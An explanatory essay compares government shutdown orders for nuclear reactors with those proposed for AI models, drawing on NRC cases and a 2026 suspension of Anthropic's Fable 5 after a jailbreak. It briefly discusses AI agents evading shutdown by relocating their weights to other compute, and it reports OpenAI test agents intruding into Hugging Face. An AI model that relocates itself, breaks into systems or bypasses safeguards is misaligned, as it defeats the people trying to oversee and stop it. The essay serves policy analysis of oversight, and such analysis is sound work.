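# Why shutdown orders may work worse for AI than for nuclear reactors

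## What a shutdown order has to achieve

A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop operating a nuclear reactor or an artificial intelligence (AI) model, wholly or in part. The power to give such orders is an ordinary part of reactor regulation, but for AI models it is still mostly a proposal. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). In November, an expert panel advised California to let state officials order emergency shutdowns (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Can a regulator order an AI model to stop as it can a reactor, and would the danger then end?

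### The licence behind a reactor order

An operating licence is permission to run a facility under continuing conditions, and the authority that grants it can later change, suspend or revoke it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercially owned nuclear plant that produces electricity, according to its *Operating Reactor Licensing*. The NRC's *Combined license (COL)* defines one form, the combined licence, which allows a company to build a plant and then, under specified conditions, operate it "at a specific site". This licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC may extend it by 20.

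A reactor's owner may run it only while its licence is in force, so the regulator can order a shutdown by withdrawing or narrowing the licence. The NRC's *§ 50.100 Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* gives the grounds, which include a material false statement in the application, a failure to build or operate the plant on the agreed terms, and a breach of the law, the licence or an NRC order. Under the widest ground, the NRC can act if a report, an inspection or any other source reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the original licence, even if the owner has broken no rule. It can also act "in whole or in part", for example by limiting what the plant may do.

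Much of the work is therefore done before any emergency begins. The regulator already knows who runs the reactor, where it is and what terms it operates under. The reactor also stays in place and is hard to hide. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article that otherwise recommends the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies, acknowledges that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than the files that contain AI models.

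Even in the favourable case of a reactor, stopping it does not make it safe at once. Operators or automatic systems can end the chain reaction suddenly, usually by driving control rods into the core. Engineers call this a scram. But the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. Without cooling, this decay heat can damage the systems that contain the radioactive material (Touran, 2011).

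### What there is to stop in an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the file contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that constitute the model, and that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

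Training is the computation that produces the weights. Serving, which engineers also call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Both need processing capacity, or compute, most of which comes from specialised AI chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it. A company with millions of users needs far more than one such cluster, but an authority worried about one dangerous copy has to consider that a few GPUs are enough to run it. This matters for enforcement because, as *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out, the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

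Most AI chips are in data centres, buildings full of computers with the electricity and cooling to run them. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent computing power over the internet from companies called cloud providers.

A shutdown depends more on who holds the model's weights than on who owns the data center. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users only send requests and receive answers. If the developer instead releases the model as open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them on whatever chips they can find.

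A model only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, points out that this output becomes action only when a surrounding program executes it, for instance by sending an email the model has written. An AI agent combines a model with such a program, has its own tools and accounts, and operates with limited human involvement. Because the program is conventional software, someone can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This works only where someone controls those permissions and knows which ones exist.

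### The steps of a shutdown

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because a switch is only a device, and stopping a system also requires somebody with authority, evidence that justifies using the switch, and rules about whose knowledge counts. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), likewise breaks an order down into practical questions about where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how anyone will check the result. A shutdown has six steps if we include the period after the stop.

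1. *Detect the danger.* Somebody has to notice a harm or a dangerous ability and connect it with a particular system. These can come apart. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from; by Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.
2. *Decide.* An authority has to judge that the evidence justifies a stop, and choose how much to stop. It also needs the legal power to do so. Perez finds no American law specific to AI that confers a power to halt a system in operation.
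3. *Reach the party in control.* Feldgoise and colleagues call this party the "intervention owner", meaning whoever has technical control over the means of stopping. It need not be the developer. Colgan and colleagues' list of parties who might have to act runs from the developer through cloud providers, data-centre operators and network companies to the electric utility.
4. *Stop the system.* The measure may be narrow, such as disconnecting one chip, or broad, such as disconnecting a whole data centre. Broad measures also hit bystanders who use the same equipment.
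5. *Verify that it has stopped.* The authority needs grounds for believing that the system is off, beyond the word of the company that ran it.
6. *Keep it stopped.* Nobody should be able to restart the system, at the same site or another, until the authority allows it.

Even all six together do not repair what the system has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may leave the instruction in force, so the business must still find out whether the money has gone and whether anyone can halt the transfer. This loosely resembles dealing with a reactor's decay heat, in that somebody still has work to do after the machine is off.

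### Three arguments for weakness, three replies

Critics who expect a shutdown order to work worse on AI than on reactors rely on three facts about AI models, and each fact affects different steps of a shutdown.

The copying argument is that copies make it harder to reach whoever controls the model, to verify that it has stopped and to keep it stopped. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help, so other copies may keep running even if the developer fully obeys the order. Barnett adds that developers already make many copies during ordinary training, because they run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save many intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. He regards proving to an outsider that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem. A regulator who closes a reactor does not have to account for copies.

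The speed argument concerns how quickly authorities can detect a problem and decide to act. Harm might follow within hours of a model's deployment, or sooner if an agent acts on its own, but an authority has to gather evidence, hear the company and draft an order. Perez observes that existing institutions are weak against catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or agency to build a record. It is probably fairer to compare an AI shutdown with a reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, which can happen automatically, than with the nuclear regulator's paperwork. Some AI companies are trying to build something similar. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI responders who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

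The argument from movable compute differs from the argument from copying because it concerns where the weights run, regardless of who holds them. It affects whether an order can stop the system and keep it stopped. If an authority closes one data centre, the operator can rent chips in another, perhaps in another country. A capable agent might conceivably arrange the move itself. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They limit their analysis to systems that cannot do this.

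The replies start from the fact that software needs hardware and advanced hardware comes from few places. A chokepoint is a supplier or facility that an activity cannot easily do without and that an authority can order to act.

Chips are the earliest chokepoint in the supply chain. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using this concentration to control the manufacture, distribution and use of chips, and so temporarily halt any training above a certain size. Refusing someone new chips mainly helps keep a system stopped, because it doesn't affect the chips already installed. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that manufacturers build chips that run only with a valid authorisation.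 An authority could then stop a system through its chips, provided nobody could defeat the mechanism.

The reply about data centres is relevant to reaching, stopping and verifying. Barnett reports that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. A large data centre has an address, an operator and conspicuously high electricity use, and in these respects it is somewhat like a reactor.

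Cloud access provides another way to stop a system. A provider that rents out compute can close a customer's account or disconnect the machines at any time. Barnett proposes that governments encourage remote access through the cloud instead of chip sales to many small buyers, so that the hardware stays where an authority can find it.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The copying argument is about running an existing model, which takes few chips, while much of the reply based on chips and data centres is about training, which takes a great many. The two positions are compatible, and Barnett holds both. He thinks the concentration of hardware makes restrictions on training workable, but that containing a dangerous model after training is substantially harder. A chokepoint alone also doesn't answer the speed argument, because it gives the authority someone to order but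 no earlier warning.

### What the order is aimed at

The answer to the opening question may therefore depend on which of four possible targets the authority wants to stop.

A training run is the largest of them. It occupies thousands of chips for as long as it lasts, so its operator cannot easily hide it. The danger lies mostly in what the finished model could do, so the authority has to base its decision on a forecast. An order that ends the run leaves the saved checkpoints behind, and somebody has to take charge of them.

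A model under internal testing is finished or nearly finished but has no public users. The developer has the weights and can switch the model off, but people outside the company may not know it exists. Barnett warns that, without reporting duties, a company could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew about it. A model can also do harm during internal testing, as happened when the agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

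A hosted model in public use is the most visible target for a shutdown order, and it is easy to identify who controls it. The developer runs the servers and can cut off every user, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 within hours of a US government order. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that a power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted models whose weights the developer has kept private. She adds that even if the developer fully complies, the order may make nobody safer if open-weight or foreign models have the same dangerous ability.

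The last target is a copy held by someone other than the developer. The holder may be a business that licensed the weights. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts such a model and runs it in rented data-centre space, outside the developer's operational control. Once the authority had traced the trouble to the firm, it would have a name and an address. It would have neither for a thief, and an open-weight model may have thousands of holders. Barnett thinks authorities might halt further spread if only a limited group had received the weights, although it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had passed them on. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it very challenging to prevent any use of weights that have reached malicious actors or the public. They list measures to limit the spread of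 dangerous models, including tighter security for the weights and limits on open release, and note that authorities could also prevent the models from being trained.

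## How regulators shut down nuclear reactors

In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to suspend operation and set out what their owners had to do before restarting them. The owners kept their licences and stayed in charge of their plants. The law also gives the NRC stronger powers, which probably help explain why owners obey its milder orders.

### What the Atomic Energy Act allows

Congress put the main powers into sections 186 to 188 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code). To revoke a licence under section 186, the NRC must follow the general federal rule on withdrawing licences and give the owner written notice and a chance to put things right, unless the owner broke the rules wilfully or public health or safety requires faster action. Once it has revoked the licence, it may immediately take back the "special nuclear material", a legal category that covers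 plutonium and enriched uranium, and so the reactor's fuel. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, the NRC may seize the fuel, or enter the plant and run it, before going through the usual procedures.

Under Section 187, the terms of every licence can change when Congress amends the Act or the NRC amends its rules. An owner therefore has no permanent right to a plant's original licence terms, although a separate rule restricts the NRC's ability to impose new requirements on existing plants.

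Unlike the other sections, Section 188 provides for keeping a reactor running. If the public needs the plant or the government needs what it produces, the Commission may take possession after revoking the licence and have the plant operated for as long as necessary, paying the owner compensation. So revoking a licence and stopping a reactor are separate decisions in American law. Congress was presumably thinking of a town that needed the electricity or a weapons programme that needed the plutonium.

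The next section of the Act, 189, gives a hearing to anyone whose interests a suspension, revocation or amendment may affect, including neighbours as well as the owner. If the NRC had to hold every hearing before acting, it could rarely act quickly.

### Stopping first and arguing afterwards

The NRC can avoid this problem by issuing an immediately effective order. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the procedure. The NRC serves the owner with a document that alleges a violation, or describes "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify action, and specifies the action required. The owner must answer under oath, normally within 20 days, admitting or denying each allegation, and can demand a hearing within the same period. If the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful,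 it can make the order binding at once, and the reactor stops while the dispute continues.

An owner who objects can ask the agency's presiding officer, who hears the case, to set aside the order's immediate effect. The owner has to present evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The NRC's staff then have to persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence for the order, which is much less than proof that an accident was coming. The officer may not suspend the order for any reason in the meantime. Even a ruling in the owner's favour has no effect until the Commission acts on it. An owner who might eventually win therefore still cannot keep the reactor running by contesting the order.

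Some of the evidence comes from inspectors who work at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and supplements them with staff from its regional offices and headquarters. Resident inspectors can easily verify a shutdown by walking into the control room and looking, but they see only part of what else happens at the plant. A plant's owner typically writes several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. The NRC concentrates on the equipment it considers most important to safety and relies on the owner to be truthful about much of the rest.

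The order usually has no expiry date. It lasts until the NRC lifts it, and the owner has to earn that.

### Five reactors and an error of addition

The five reactors of 1979 were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and the two units of the Surry plant in Virginia. None had suffered an accident. The fault was in a computer program that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used to calculate how much an earthquake would strain the pipes in the reactors' safety systems.

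An earthquake shakes a pipe both sideways and up and down, and the two motions can push it in the same direction or in opposite ones. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), the program added the two loads with their signs, so a negative load cancelled part of a positive one. This is valid only with a much more complex analysis that follows the motions through time. If the sideways shaking puts a load of +10 on a pipe support and the vertical shaking puts −8 on it, the program would return 2. Adding the sizes of the loads gives 18, and the method in newer programs, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8, so a support only strong enough for a load of 2 might well fail.

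Denton (1979), the director of reactor regulation who signed the Surry orders, concluded that an earthquake could compromise the backup safety systems the plant depended on for protection. When a company president in Maine telegraphed President Carter about the shutdowns, Denton wrote back that a single earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the systems designed to cope with it.

The NRC took much longer to understand the problem than to act on it. According to a notice it published that May (NRC, 1979), Beaver Valley's owner had reported a related design error in October 1978. Two programs gave different stresses for the same pipes, and repeated enquiries failed to establish why. The explanation came at a meeting on 8 March 1979. The next day the NRC learned that the other four reactors shared the error, and over the weekend its staff reviewed calculations at Stone & Webster's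 office in Boston. The orders, issued on 13 March, gave the owners 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below its normal boiling point. Beaver Valley's owner had already stopped its reactor on 9 March, and Surry 2 was off for repairs.

The NRC at first thought that Maine Yankee might restart by the end of April and Surry by early June, if everything went well. But it didn't end the Maine Yankee order until 24 May, and Surry 1 had to wait until August. According to the NRC's *Order* lifting the Surry 1 suspension, the owner had reworked 63 pipe calculations. Nineteen led to changes in the plant, but only four of those involved supports that an earthquake would have overstressed. The others had causes such as heat stresses or differences between the drawings and the plant as built.

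Five months was a long shutdown for four earthquake-related faults, but nobody could have known there were only four without the recalculation. Nobody had asked for a hearing, and the NRC let Surry 1 restart before the work was complete. The owner had to finish checking the remaining pipe supports within 60 days, and to shut the reactor down again if the site's instruments registered shaking above a hundredth of the force of gravity.

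### Peach Bottom, where the fault was in the staff

On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. The NRC's first findings, summarised in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), were that for at least five months one or more of the control-room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, especially on the night shift, and that managers either knew or should have known.

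NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) states that the agency ordered the shutdown because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The NRC had not found a broken pipe or a faulty pump. Under a licensing system, the owner has to keep satisfying the regulator that operation is safe, so the regulator can act on a loss of confidence without predicting an accident.

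The company had to submit a detailed plan before it could request a restart. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). Two years after the order, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift it (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*), and added a checklist of technical items to complete before the plant could run at full power. Unit 2 stayed off until 22 May 1989 and Unit 3 until 11 December (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). Most of that time was spent fixing the management problems that had allowed the sleeping.

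GAO counts the Peach Bottom order as the only enforcement order to shut an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years. The count leaves out the 1979 orders, perhaps because they arose from a design error rather than misconduct. It also leaves out 1983, when the NRC ordered five reactors to stop within 30 days so that their owners could inspect cooling pipes for cracks, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Even with these included, such orders are rare, and officials get little practice in deciding whether to issue one.

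### Davis-Besse and the order nobody issued

The lack of practice showed in 2001. That spring, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. If a tube broke off, cooling water would escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required stopping the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop the reactor for refuelling anyway.

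The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the responsible director concluded that the plant could run until 16 February with some extra precautions. FirstEnergy agreed to that date, and the staff never issued the order.

The inspection found cracked tubes, much as the staff had predicted. It also found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid, which they had not predicted. Boric acid from the leaking cooling water had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months, with large uncertainties.

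The NRC's inspector general investigated the delay and found that it was due "in large part" to a wish to spare FirstEnergy money. He also thought the agency had come to demand absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of the Commission. He replied that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that the tubes posed no significant danger before February, and that the inspection proved them right about the tubes. The draft order, he said, was only a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a later date. He considered it unfair to judge the decision by the hole, since nobody had known about it, but he conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

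Meserve's defence of the experts seems reasonable, but a regulator that weighs only the danger it has identified will undervalue a shutdown, because a stopped reactor can be opened and searched for other dangers. GAO's criticism is harder to answer than the inspector general's because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used guidance meant for requests to amend a licence. Its risk estimate was flawed and probably too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC replied that its guidance was sufficient.

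The plant's resident inspectors knew of boric acid on the lid and in the air monitors, but they did not recognise what it might mean and did not pass on everything they saw. Meanwhile, the NRC was rating the owner a good performer, so it inspected the plant less often.

After the hole was discovered, the NRC easily kept the reactor shut down. FirstEnergy could not restart it without the NRC's approval, and a special panel drew up a checklist covering the equipment, the company's safety programmes and its readiness to operate. FirstEnergy fitted a new lid and replaced the plant's management. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004 and issued a further order at the same time. By then the shutdown and the preparations for restart had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

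### Biblis, an unlawful order that worked

On 15 March 2011, four days after the start of the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the German states with nuclear plants agreed to shut down Germany's seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed their safety. They called this a moratorium. German states supervise nuclear plants, so each state then had to issue an order to carry out the decision.

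Hesse sent its order to the energy company RWE on 18 March 2011. RWE stopped Biblis A the same day; Biblis B was already off for maintenance. On 1 April RWE sued. Hesse had not declared the order immediately enforceable, so under German law the lawsuit suspended it. RWE could then have tried to restart Biblis A, but it did not. On 30 June parliament voted to amend Germany's Atomic Energy Act, and when the change took effect in August, eight reactors, including both at Biblis, lost their permission to generate power.

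Hesse's higher administrative court did not rule on the order until February 2013, when it held the order unlawful. Hesse had not given RWE a hearing beforehand and had not properly established that Biblis met the nuclear law's conditions for a shutdown. The accident in Japan and the political decision in Berlin that followed did not satisfy those conditions. That December the federal administrative court refused to allow an appeal, and RWE later claimed about €235 million in damages.

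None of this restarted Biblis. The reactor had been shut down for almost two years by the time of the first judgment, and the order's failure in court left a dispute over money.

### The heat that remains after a scram

These orders gave operators hours or days to comply, but a scram takes seconds. In an emergency it normally happens automatically, when instruments detect strong shaking, excess power or a loss of cooling. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and cutting the current lets the rods fall in by gravity. In a boiling water reactor, such as those at Fukushima Daiichi, water pressure drives the rods up from below. In both types, the rods absorb neutrons that would have split more uranium atoms, which stops the chain reaction.

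The rods have no effect on the decay heat. A standard approximation, which goes back to work that the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published in 1948, gives the heat as a share of the reactor's earlier power:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. Textbooks give slightly different values for the first number in the formula.

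Suppose a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for roughly 1,000 MW of electricity, has run at full power for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. After one hour, t is 3,600. The first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032, and the difference between the unrounded terms is 0.163. Multiplying by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or about 1.1% of full power.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
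|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | about 190 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | about 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | about 14 MW |

The formula gives no value at the moment of shutdown, so the first row shows the value one second later. The formula is rough for about the first ten seconds, but more careful calculations also put the starting figure at 6 or 7%.

The heat falls steeply at first and then very slowly, dropping by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day. Fourteen megawatts can still boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour, and somebody has to replace that water or remove the heat another way.

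Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running when an earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, and all three shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and emergency diesel generators started up. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The cores were still producing heat, and the operators lost the means to keep cooling them, although some backup systems ran for a while. Fuel in Unit 1 began to melt that evening, and Units 3 and 2 followed over the next few days. Hot fuel cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in several of the buildings.

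All three chain reactions had ended before the wave arrived.

### Why reactor orders hold

The NRC's orders to Surry each identified one licence, one company and one plant in Surry County, Virginia. None of these could change in 48 hours. A large reactor is part of a site with cooling water, heavy power lines and a containment building, and its owner cannot move it to another site.

The fuel is also hard to replace or move. A large core holds about 100 tonnes of uranium. Making another requires enriching more uranium and manufacturing more fuel assemblies, in plants that also need licences. Used fuel is so radioactive that it can travel only in heavy shielded casks. A spare core would also be useless without a spare reactor, and reactors can take years to build. Builders poured the first structural concrete for Vogtle 3, a reactor in the US state of Georgia, in 2013, and it entered commercial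 service in 2023. An owner who objects to a shutdown order therefore can't quickly switch to a new reactor, whereas an AI developer might be able to run the same weights in another building.

So in practice, the owner has to satisfy the regulator to earn money from the plant again. This probably explains much of the obedience in these cases. FirstEnergy had a strong financial reason to restart Davis-Besse, so it replaced the lid and the managers.

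The regulator also depends on the owner after the shutdown. The fuel continues to produce decay heat, so operators must stay on duty, pumps need electricity, and someone must look after the used fuel for years. A shutdown order therefore works best when the company that receives it remains solvent, competent and willing to cooperate.

A shutdown order cannot end an accident already under way. If the lining at Davis-Besse had burst in January 2002, the cooling water would have escaped, and the outcome would have depended on the backup systems and the people running them. An order to stop the chain reaction would not have helped at Fukushima Daiichi either, where the operators needed water and electricity.

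## Switching off a model that its developer hosts

A customer's software sends requests to a hosted model over the internet, through an access point that the developer runs, called an API (application programming interface). Each request contains the input text, the name of the model, and a key, which is a long password that identifies the customer's account. Software at the access point checks the key, looks up the model's name and passes the text to a group of chips that have the weights in memory. The answer comes back by the same route.

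The quickest way to stop such a model is to refuse requests at the access point. The developer removes the model from the list of available models, and anyone who requests it gets an error message or an answer from a different model. If the trouble comes from one account, the developer can instead revoke that customer's keys. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), for example, the US government asked Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off one telecommunications company's access to its Mythos model in spring 2026. A source close to Anthropic said that the developer quickly did so.

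Neither measure stops the model. The weights are still in the chips' memory, and the developer's own staff may have another way to reach them. To stop the model, the developer has to end the serving programs, which clears the weights from the chips and interrupts any agent relying on them.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models, through their own access points and customer accounts, so each has to cut off access itself. Other companies build a model into a product and forward requests to it, and their service fails when the source does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might be calling a suspended model without knowing it, through an internal tool, an alternative name for the model, or a rule that passes failed requests from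 one model to another.

After the shutdown, the weights are still in storage, and the developer can load them onto the chips again, probably within minutes or hours. Nothing has to cool down, and nobody has to make new fuel. The chips can run a different model in the meantime, so the developer loses one product's income but keeps the use of its most expensive equipment, while the owner of a closed reactor loses the use of the reactor.

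### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

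Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

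Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told reporters that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said a call at 1 pm Eastern time gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic left the models running.

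Anthropic received the formal order later, at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a signed letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He warned of civil and criminal penalties.

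Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), place the 90-minute deadline in this letter, but the timing makes that unlikely. Ninety minutes from 5:21 would have ended at 6:51, and Anthropic did not announce the suspension on its status page until about 8:50, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) (the copy shows 12:50 am, apparently in universal time). Anthropic also says that the letter took effect immediately. The deadline was probably given in the earlier phone call, as both Axios and Herrera and Nolan report, although neither of Anthropic's statements mentions the deadline.

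Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, though Lutnick had not told it to switch anything off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to remove the model from the market. That fits their earlier demands, which concerned the models as a whole and had nothing to do with foreigners.

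The resellers followed the same evening. At about 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud business announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming assistant and kept the other Claude models. By about 10 pm users had lost access. Anthropic and its resellers therefore took between three and a half and five hours to cut off access after the letter, or about nine hours after the phone call that Anthropic did not obey.

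The second demand presumably differed from the first in having legal force. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It is doubtful that the rules covered this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of a hosted model receive answers but never see the weights, and that the department's earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Like the German order to Biblis, this one took effect before any court could examine it.

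### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side in a post the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks considered a bypass that gives access to a cyberweapon serious almost by definition.

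Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said on 12 June that a user had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company added that other public models could find them too, and complained that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

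Anthropic's first statement slightly understated the finding. On 30 June the company wrote that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It still considered this routine defensive work, and said the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the order and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

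Anthropic seems to have the better case about what Amazon had found, although much of the public evidence came through Anthropic. The government's more general worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that allows a wide range of harmful uses. A friendly tester had found a small hole in the safeguards within two days of launch. An official could reasonably lose confidence in them for these reasons, even without being able to name a harm the hole had caused, much as the NRC lost confidence in Peach Bottom's owner.

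The NRC, however, was applying a standard that the owner already knew. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. Nobody had published a test that Fable 5 could pass or fail, which left room for other explanations of the order. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

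Sacks's choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model may also have been less of a choice than it sounds. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, but a fix requires designing a new safeguard, training it and checking that it doesn't block too much legitimate work. If the deadline was really 90 minutes, withdrawal was probably the only way to meet it.

### The terms of return

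Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Commerce first eased its block on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that Lutnick wrote there were now "appropriate safeguards" to let certain trusted partners use the model. The list of partners contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model.

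Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, and customers of the three big cloud companies got it back soon after, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners.

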